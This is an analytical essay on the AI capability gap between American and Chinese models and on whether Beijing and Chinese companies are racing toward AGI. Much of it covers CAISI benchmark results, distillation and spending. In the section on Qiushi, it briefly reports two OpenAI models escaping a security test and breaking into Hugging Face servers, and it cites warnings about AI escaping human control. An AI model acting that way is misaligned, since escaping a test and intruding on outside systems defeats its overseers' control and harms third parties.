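| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
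| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| FrontierScience | Difficult science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
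| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Overall rating | All five subjects | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | – |

CAISI calculated the overall ratings with a method from exam design. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of solving it divided by the chance of failing.

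GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds of solving a given task were 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time (odds of 1), GPT-5.5 would succeed 12.5/13.5 ≈ 93% of the time. On an easier task that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6% of the time, a difference of only 4.6 points, which is why the mathematics tests no longer separate the models. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so most of the gaps in the table are smaller than the one between 50% and 93%.

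Much of the 460-point gap is due to timing, because CAISI ran its test in the month GPT-5.5 came out. V4 trailed Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, by only 199 points. On tasks that Opus 4.6 solved about 75% of the time, V4 would succeed half the time. V4 also scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. The release of a new American model can therefore more than double the gap in a day.

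In DeepSeek's own results, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so it was probably running the model properly.

Part of the difference comes from whether a benchmark is public. Questions from a public benchmark can leak into a model's training data, or a developer can train the model on similar ones. V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. But V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, so the kind of task matters too. V4 was weakest on unfamiliar puzzles and on tasks that required many steps with software tools,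 and strongest on hard questions.

Even two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, but CAISI measured 25.4%. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, software and limits on computing. Comparing a Chinese company's own score with CAISI's score for an American model would understate the American model's lead if the American company had also reported a higher score than CAISI measured.

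V4's one clear advantage was cost. In September 2025 NIST had reported that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. By May 2026 V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven tests.

### The summer of 2026

At the start of 2026, there was little sign that the gap was closing. In December, CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi scored 93% on a mathematics test, slightly more than GPT-5, but solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 74%.

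Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with about eight for V4.

A change in the tests may explain some of this improvement. CAISI's July results included no abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly. On the eight tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 beat V4 by more than three percentage points only on the hacking challenges, and it did slightly worse on PortBench. A model that only matched V4 would have been about ten months behind by mid-June, because two more months had passed. GLM-5.2 did better than that, but the drop from eight months to six is too small, and the tests too different, to prove that the overall gap narrowed.

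There was stronger evidence that the gap had narrowed in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. K3 ranked third on a general index, but it did less well in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models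 did so on 20 tasks on average.

News reports that month described Chinese models catching up quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 10 to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described growing pressure on American companies. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.

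These percentages depend heavily on the difficulty of the tests. In CAISI's results, V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one set of mathematics problems and 55% behind on the hacking challenges. The average gap can shrink because models have reached top marks on the easier tests, even if the weaker model has made no progress on the hard ones. A steady fall in the gap on an unchanged set of tests would be good evidence that China was catching up, but a single figure of 3% is a poor guide to how many months behind it is.

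Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made the gap in hacking look smaller still. The company had trained it specifically for hacking and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that the model could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, five months earlier. Anthropic had an interest in warning about a competitor's open model, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

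The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that nobody should still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Its main example was the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which was five months, only one month shorter. The change in who could use the technology was more important, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards.

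### Did the gap widen again?

Reports in late November suggested the trend might reverse. Ahmed wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because their developers faced export controls, a still-maturing domestic chip industry and a crackdown on copying American models.

This was a warning that the gap might be as much as nine months. That would be almost no change from CAISI's overall estimate of eight months in May, and well within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch found for earlier years. It would be a sharp widening from the four to seven months that UK AISI found in July, but that figure covered only hacking.

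China's lag grows by a month every month until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. An estimate made the week after K3 came out will therefore look better for China than one made just before. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months in a 2026 report that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation. A range that wide is more believable than any single number because the tests disagree so much.

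All these estimates also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. CAISI was able to test one model that was not on general sale, Mythos Preview, for example. It earned 57% of the available marks for exploiting browser flaws, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A comparison limited to models on general sale would have missed almost half of the American lead over GLM-5.2 on this test.

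A related problem is that lags in months are usually counted from the day an American company releases a model, which it may already have had for some time. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind if the count started from the announcement. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of its launch, and Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was only two weeks. The public gap is therefore more likely to understate the true gap than to overstate it, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

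### Distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have kept up partly by distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the ability from scratch. Companies often distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

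In July 2026 Anthropic said that its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap in this way (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data on which Chinese companies train. Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter export controls, and the committees were arguing for action against Chinese models, so neither is a neutral source. Fraudulent accounts leave records, so investigators can probably tell whether the copying took place, but it is much harder for them to know how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

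The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked K3's weak hacking scores to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. The link is plausible, because a developer can copy only the answers it receives, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But a simpler explanation is that Moonshot had not trained K3 much for hacking. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for it, and had a much stronger model within weeks of K3's launch.

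The House committees called China's progress "apparent" because, in their view, so much of it came from American models. The source makes no difference to the claim about how far Chinese models trail American ones, because a model that learned from Claude how to repair software can still repair software. It would get the same score on CAISI's tests however it had learned.

Distillation matters more for the claim that America could slow down without losing its lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, researchers and data and what comes from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They argue that the current lag matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down.

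If American companies stopped training stronger models but left their existing ones online, Chinese developers could close much of the gap by continuing to distill those models. Distillation would be less help in taking the lead, because there would be no stronger American models to copy. American companies would keep more of their lead if they could stop the copying before they slowed down. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a similar point in 2023 about open publication.

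If Chinese models fall further behind after American companies' reported crackdown on distillation, that would suggest distillation had helped them a lot. But Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in the same month as Ahmed's report, so it will be hard to tell whether the crackdown or the loss of chips widened the gap.

### Scoring "years, not months"

Epoch's later measurements suggest that Chinese models trailed American ones by less than the "years, not months" that Toner, Xiao and Ding gave in June 2023. If Chinese models were never more than 14 months behind, the best Chinese model in June 2023 was at least as good as the best American model of about April 2022.

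Under the same limit, Chinese developers would have matched the models that began the debate by about January 2024 for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and by about May 2024 for GPT-4. That fits scattered reports in 2024 that models from Moonshot, Baidu and Zhipu had reached GPT-4's level on some measures. By January 2025 Chinese developers had clearly passed the original GPT-4, as R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

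These dates are uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 134, and Chinese developers in 2023 could have trained on public test questions, which would make their models look better than they were. Ernie Bot's early mistakes were also a reason to trust Chinese researchers' own, longer estimates over the test scores. "Years, not months" was therefore probably wrong when Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote it, but only modestly, and they had good grounds for it. It would be clearly wrong in 2026, because even the longest current estimate is 12 months.

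The weaker claim, that Chinese models were behind, was right in 2023 and still is. No Chinese model has yet led Epoch's index, and V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 all trailed the best American models in independent tests. But the policy argument depends on the size of the lead. In 2023, a lead of around a year would have left room for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted, even if Chinese developers had kept working at full speed. The same pause could use up most or all of a lead of four to eight months.

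## What the Chinese government and companies did after DeepSeek

If China's leaders had neglected AGI because they thought Chinese companies could not build strong models, R1 gave them a reason to reconsider. Their conduct since January 2025 is therefore a better test of the intent claim than any evidence available in 2023 and 2024, when people made it. Chinese companies need a separate test, because several of them wanted AGI whatever Beijing thought of it.

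### The debate in April 2025

Three months after R1's release, ChinaTalk published a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The Believer relies mostly on signals from China's leadership. Within weeks of the release, Liang Wenfeng had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. In February 2025 Wen Gao, who had once briefed Xi on AI, called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and wrote of a transition from weak to strong AI. Several local governments had their own AGI initiatives. The Believer also argues that Chinese thinkers would not worry about extinction from AGI unless they thought someone could build it. The Believer gives little weight to calm official statements, because a government in a race would not want to alarm its rival.

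The Skeptic examines what followed these signals. After the Politburo's ambiguous reference to AGI in 2023, the industry ministry listed AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were supposed to build data centres with 1,024 chips, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. Liang's meeting with Li was apparently about the government's annual work report, which promoted wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the Party's science commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

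ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It saw no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no central project, and an enormous funding gap between Chinese and American labs. It also objected to the question, because founders such as Liang and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin dreamed of AGI while officials wanted practical results. Events since then have weakened some of the Skeptic's arguments and strengthened others.

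### What the state's money was for

The Believer's best financial evidence was a five-year, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) programme that the state-owned Bank of China announced in January 2025. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", and every major economic ministry sent someone to the launch.

However, the programme offers loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, so companies will have to repay much of the money. It covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other aircraft. The bank gave priority to computing centres in eight national hubs, which would help anyone who trains large models, but $28 billion a year across so many industries looks like ordinary industrial policy. The Skeptic contrasts it with Stargate,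 OpenAI's data-centre project, whose backers intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing power alone.

Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is even harder to reconcile with a race. In July 2025, Washington decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Within weeks, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), the Chinese internet regulator had accused Nvidia of being able to disable the chips remotely and had pressed leading technology companies to order fewer of them and use domestic ones instead. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) also describes pressure from China's leaders to use domestic hardware.

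Beijing gave up some computing power in the short term to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and wanted it before the Americans, would probably have let its laboratories buy every good chip they could get. Beijing's choice is more consistent with expecting a long contest, or with caring more about supply and security than about who reaches AGI first.

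### Advice to the Politburo, and the "AI Plus" plan

In April 2025, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI, with a briefing by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. A ChinaTalk contributor inferred from the guest list that Xi's chosen experts thought more like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that AI could escape human control, than like Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian treats the briefing as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with China's top leaders.

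The leaders wanted their guests' advice, but the guest list doesn't show whether they took it. Their main AI policy that year was the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in late August. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan's opening section sets a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but doesn't specify whether these are percentages of people, households or companies.

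Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* quotes Matt Sheehan's observation that the AI Plus plan "doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes" and pays relatively little attention to frontier AI. ChinaTalk found the plan's tone intensely urgent, but the urgency was about getting industries and officials to use AI. The plan therefore supports the Skeptic, who had joked in April that the slogan meant "AI + literally anything but AGI".

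Some AI Plus money could still support AGI research, even though ministers approved the plan for more practical reasons. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research as work on agents or on AI for science, both of which fit the State Council's goals.

### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The Skeptic's argument about the ambiguous Chinese term became much weaker in March 2026, when the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). In the plan, the government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (Qian's translation). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

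The planners again used 通用人工智能, the term the Politburo had used in 2023. But in the next sentence they used a different term, 通用大模型, to promote "general-purpose large models". Qian points out that this treats the two as separate tracks. If the planners had only wanted versatile models like ChatGPT, they would hardly have needed the first term as well. This is good evidence that Beijing now has an official interest in AGI, which it did not clearly have when Lovely and Gwern were writing.

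The five-year plan's clause on AGI is much weaker evidence of a race. It uses the cautious verb "explore" and sets no budget, deadline or lead agency. The plan's executive summary also doesn't mention AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that the planners probably didn't understand how important AGI would be, because the clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. They may equally have understood its importance but doubted that anyone would achieve AGI by 2030.

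They may also have meant something different by AGI. Many of the Chinese scientists whom Qian quotes expect it to come through robots. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (Z.ai), describes a loop in which a model learns to understand and predict the physical world, a robot acts on its predictions, and the results become new training data. American laboratories expect a much faster loop, in which AI writes the code for better AI. Qian notes that the Chinese version suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. The plan also names robotics ("embodied AI") in the same sentence as AGI. Spending on robots is therefore hard to interpret, because it could be meant to advance AGI or to replace retiring factory workers.

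Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the rest of the plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasised the government's pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing.

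Beijing's five-year plan was ambitious about technology in general, and its measures for AI were mostly about chips and adoption. The planners wanted high-performance AI chips, the software to support them, and research on new model architectures, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that the planners prioritized broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, published just before the plan came out, Arcesati also expected its main themes to be self-reliance and wider use.

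### Alibaba's promise

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has talked about AGI more openly than any Chinese official. In February 2025 the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years on hardware for AI and cloud computing, more than it had spent in the previous ten years. Wu said that Alibaba's "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI". He gave a commercial reason, arguing that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so an AI that could do more than 80% of what people do would create the world's largest industry.

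In September Wu told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would be only a beginning. He said AI had started by learning from human text and was now learning to act for people by using tools and writing code. In a third stage, he said, it would learn directly from the physical world, improve itself and surpass people. Afra took the speech as a sign that Chinese technology bosses, who had avoided grand visions since the government's crackdown on their companies in 2020 and 2021, were willing to talk about the future again. Jordan Schneider, who introduced Afra's column, thought Wu seemed sincere but that a wish to appeal to investors better explained the speech. Alibaba's share price had risen on news of its growing cloud business and AI spending.

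Alibaba's accounts support Schneider's scepticism. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, reports that Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on a food delivery price war in the quarter when Wu gave his speech. Its total capital spending that quarter was 31.5 billion yuan. A company concentrating its resources on AGI would not have spent more on food delivery than on all its capital projects, including data centres.

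A year later Alibaba's priorities had changed. Its capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 (东方财富网, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026), while its losses on food delivery shrank. By the middle of the year it had spent 190 billion of the promised 380 billion yuan (叶, *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*, 2026), so it was slightly ahead of schedule. In September it announced a goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, up from the five or six that Goldman Sachs estimated it had.

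About two months after that goal was set, on 19 November, Wu said that Alibaba might cut its long-term computing targets because governments around the world were changing their rules on computing power. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that he also cited new export controls when he forecast slower growth for the cloud business.

In a published transcript of his opening remarks that day, Wu justified the spending by citing customer demand and a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030. He did not mention AGI. He was speaking to investors on an earnings call, so the omission doesn't show that he had lost interest in AGI. But he has said that he expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. If he is right, they would make sense even for a company that didn't expect AGI. Alibaba's AI spending therefore looks more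 like competition for customers than a race to AGI, whatever Wu believes.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu

The start-ups fit the idea of a race between companies better, because building models is their main business. In 2025 Liang said that DeepSeek was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and other inputs as well as text. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that his company was doing research related to superintelligence and aimed "to lead the world". Tang and Yang both spoke at AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

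Zhang had a reason to exaggerate in the interview about his loop, because Zhipu was about to sell shares to the public. But Zhipu kept talking this way after it listed in Hong Kong. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

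Qian points to the opposite problem, which is that some companies do such work without talking about AGI. Chinese peers regard MiniMax as a commercial company with no ambition to build AGI, although its chief executive has compared the road to AGI to the Long March. In February 2026 MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Automating programming is useful to any software company, but it is also the first step in the American plan for self-improving AI. A Chinese company could therefore make progress towards AGI without deciding to race, and outsiders who looked only for mentions of AGI would miss it.

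Qian reports that many researchers in China think DeepSeek and perhaps Zhipu are the only Chinese laboratories really pursuing AGI. It is unclear whether even these two expect to reach it before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because both have much less computing power.

### Spending in 2026

In April 2025 the Skeptic compared Alibaba's promised spending, averaged over three years, with what the large American cloud companies spent in 2024. The table repeats the comparison with figures for 2026. The American figures are company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alibaba's figure is its spending from April to September, doubled to give a yearly rate.

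| Company | Skeptic's comparison | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $17.5 billion a year (planned) | about $35 billion |
| Amazon | $77.8 billion (2024) | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion (2024) | $170 billion |
| Google | $52.6 billion (2024) | $195–205 billion |

Alibaba was spending at twice the rate it had promised but still fell further behind Amazon, whose spending was 4.4 times Alibaba's planned rate in the first comparison and is about 6 times Alibaba's actual rate in the second. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined total of over $210 billion. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $17 billion, or a twelfth as much.

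These figures include ordinary buildings and equipment as well as AI, and they leave out ByteDance, one of China's biggest chip buyers. Neither problem is likely to explain a twelvefold difference. The Skeptic's argument about money has become stronger since April 2025.

The Skeptic blamed the gap on a shortage of "belief in AGI", not of chips, an explanation that has held up less well. By August 2026 the head of Alibaba's data centres was saying that almost none of his chips were idle. The following month, an employee told 叶 that the company built its large AI servers as soon as it had chips for them. Alibaba has an interest in making demand sound strong, and its chips may be busier than those in half-empty local government data centres. But a lack of chips now seems to limit the largest companies more than a lack of belief in AGI does. Low spending in China is therefore poor evidence that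 its companies don't want to build AGI.

### Alarm in the Party's journal

Official warnings about AI became much more specific in 2026. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The commentator Zhong Yan, writing on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, treated the incident as evidence that AI could escape human control. But he wrote that refusing to develop or use AI was "by no means" the answer. He criticised Europe for rules that held back innovation and America for neglecting safety.

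By September, Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers had described, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a government safety framework that includes a warning that AI might show a self-accelerating trend. But Thorbecke also found that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

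The strongest warning came on 16 November, in a *Qiushi* essay by Qing Yuan on the global governance of AI. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers took the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, but the reference to human survival is clear either way.

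The essay offers a lot of support for the hope that China will show restraint. Qing called for safety red lines, systems for monitoring and emergency response, and AI that always remains under human control. Leaders who agreed with Qing would have a strong reason not to rush to build a self-improving system.

The essay can also be read as a sign of urgency. In the same passage, Qing wanted governments to leave companies room to experiment and to make full use of AI's value to the economy. He did not call for a slowdown. He also condemned unilateral export controls, one of the main obstacles to faster Chinese progress. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has reason to fear that a rival will control it.

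Much of the essay fits neither reading. Qing gave far more space to deepfakes, poor countries' lack of computing power and weak international institutions than to loss of control. He presented a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a major Chinese initiative, and proposed starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. A government that has just set up a global institution has a particular reason to emphasize frightening risks that cross borders, because they are a good argument for such institutions.

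The essay is better evidence of what people near the top of the Party believe than of what they plan to do. It supports the Believer's argument that nobody fears AGI without taking it seriously, and it weakens the Skeptic's claim that nobody in the leadership compound was "feeling the AGI". It does not refute ChinaTalk's more careful finding about timelines, because Qing gave no date. He may have been expressing the journal's view rather than announcing a change of policy. But *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning almost word for word in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors had published the original warning deliberately.

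Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. The next day Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said that both wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's account was short and added little. A government that wants to slow down could make promises this vague, but so could one that is racing and wants to avoid accidents.

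### Whether the state has an AGI project

ChinaTalk said two signs could change its verdict. One of them, a change in the tone of public statements, has appeared. A Five-Year Plan now includes AGI, and the Party's theory journal has discussed an intelligence explosion.

There is much less evidence of the other sign, a centralisation of resources. The state does support laboratories that are interested in AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expects models that simulate the physical world to become the main route to AGI. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that had designed more than 100 new neural networks in two days and fed its own experience back into training. State-led funds also invested in Zhipu in March 2025, although ChinaTalk considered the sums small by American standards. But these are separate efforts. Qian, who wrote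 after the Five-Year Plan came out, called Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and described the Chinese movement towards AGI as bottom-up and "not a secretive Manhattan Project".

The industry still looked scattered in late November 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, compared with three American companies at the frontier. One, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks this variety makes China harder to beat, since the failure of one or two companies would not remove it from the frontier. However, each company also has to share a limited supply of chips with many others.

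In November 2026 Alibaba was training the next version of its Qwen model on chips it designs, and was also renting out computing power to carmakers, biotechnology firms and state-owned companies. Nothing about its use of the chips suggests that the state is gathering them for a secret programme. None of this rules out such a programme, or a decision to create one that has not yet been carried out.

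## How the claimants and their critics responded

DeepSeek's success also started an argument about whether the people who had played down Chinese AI would admit their mistakes. In 2025 thedudeabides, a LessWrong member who claims to be a game theorist, published *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* The author accused the forum of being "confidently wrong in a specific direction" and mostly refusing to acknowledge it, and asked how many readers had called for a pause because they believed Western laboratories were the only serious players. Connor Leahy and Garrison Lovely, two of the people whose predictions the author listed, replied in the comments.

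### The list of failed predictions

The post's appendix lists "bad predictions" by Leahy, Lovely, Eva_B, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and several others. In a shorter list, the author credits four forum members with good predictions or open minds. The author saw a systematic tendency to underestimate China's technical ability and its commitment to AI. A hand-picked list can't establish such a tendency, because it doesn't show how many people on the forum predicted the opposite or made no prediction.

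The entries also make different claims. Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete on AGI, and R1 was strong evidence against the claim about resources. Lovely had written that a report to Congress contained no evidence that China was racing, and a later model could not make that statement false. One commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that the Party would prefer narrow AI that it could control, and asked whether that view was wrong. The author did not answer and instead offered Leahy's prediction as an example.

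A commenter called Knight Lee distinguished more carefully between the charges. Lee wrote that events had proved people wrong if they thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and had surprised those who expected it to be secret rather than open. But Lee called the idea that the West can't usefully slow down because China won't follow the author's own theory.

The post only hints at that theory. The author came closer to stating it when another commenter, Dana, asked whether China would now prefer an AGI race to an agreed pause. The author replied that people who wanted to stop AI development had always claimed China wanted to pause too, and that there was now proof it was not pausing. But Chinese companies had kept building models while American companies did the same. This shows that China would not stop alone, but it is little evidence of what China would do if America stopped first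 or offered a treaty.

The author also made an argument that does not depend on what Beijing wants. If any one of many countries can cause a disaster by refusing to stop, a pause fails unless all of them join, and China is only one of them. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but it was nearly as serious before DeepSeek.

### Leahy's reply

Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, had said on a podcast in 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". He replied that only American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had been stoking a race to AGI at the time. "They got what they asked for," he wrote, and others had since joined in. He said he had been trying to stop people from creating a race by talking about one, and that his more recent interviews reflected how much worse things had become. He compared himself to someone who said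 in 2006 that there was no recession and was criticized in 2008 because there was one.

The comparison is unfair because Leahy was talking about risk, which concerns the future, and did not say that China was not racing. An economist who said in 2006 that there was no appreciable risk of a recession would have been wrong, even though the recession had not yet begun. Leahy's statement was right, or nearly right, about who was racing in 2023, but wrong about the risk.

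His account of how the race began has some support. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out. The idea spread in Washington that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, and American policy came to focus on using chips to slow China down. So officials were acting as if there were a race before DeepSeek became famous. It is much less certain that they caused anyone in China to join one. ChatGPT's success gave Chinese companies reason enough to compete, and Helen Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that America would try to cut off its technology.

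The author kept demanding to know whether Leahy had updated his views, and took his silence as proof that he had not. Another commenter said that Leahy obviously had.

### Lovely's reply

Lovely, who posts on the forum as garrison, restored the context of his quotation, including his caveat that China might be rushing to build AGI. He wrote that V3 and R1 were impressive but had not advanced "the absolute capabilities frontier". He added that they might have advanced what a developer could achieve at a given cost, but that outsiders did not know how efficiently American companies trained their models. In the fuller copy of the thread, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, he thought R1 was consistent with Gwern's view that China was capable of "extremely high quality world-class followup", but admitted that Gwern's passage about China having no interest or investment in an AI arms race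 had not held up as well.

Lovely still did not think DeepSeek was evidence that "China" was racing, because a company is not a state. He likewise thought that some American companies were racing to AGI, with varying levels of government support, but that the United States was not. However, he believed DeepSeek had made the Party more interested in AGI and "changed the landscape a lot". The mention of AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan fits this view, although DeepSeek may not have been the reason for it.

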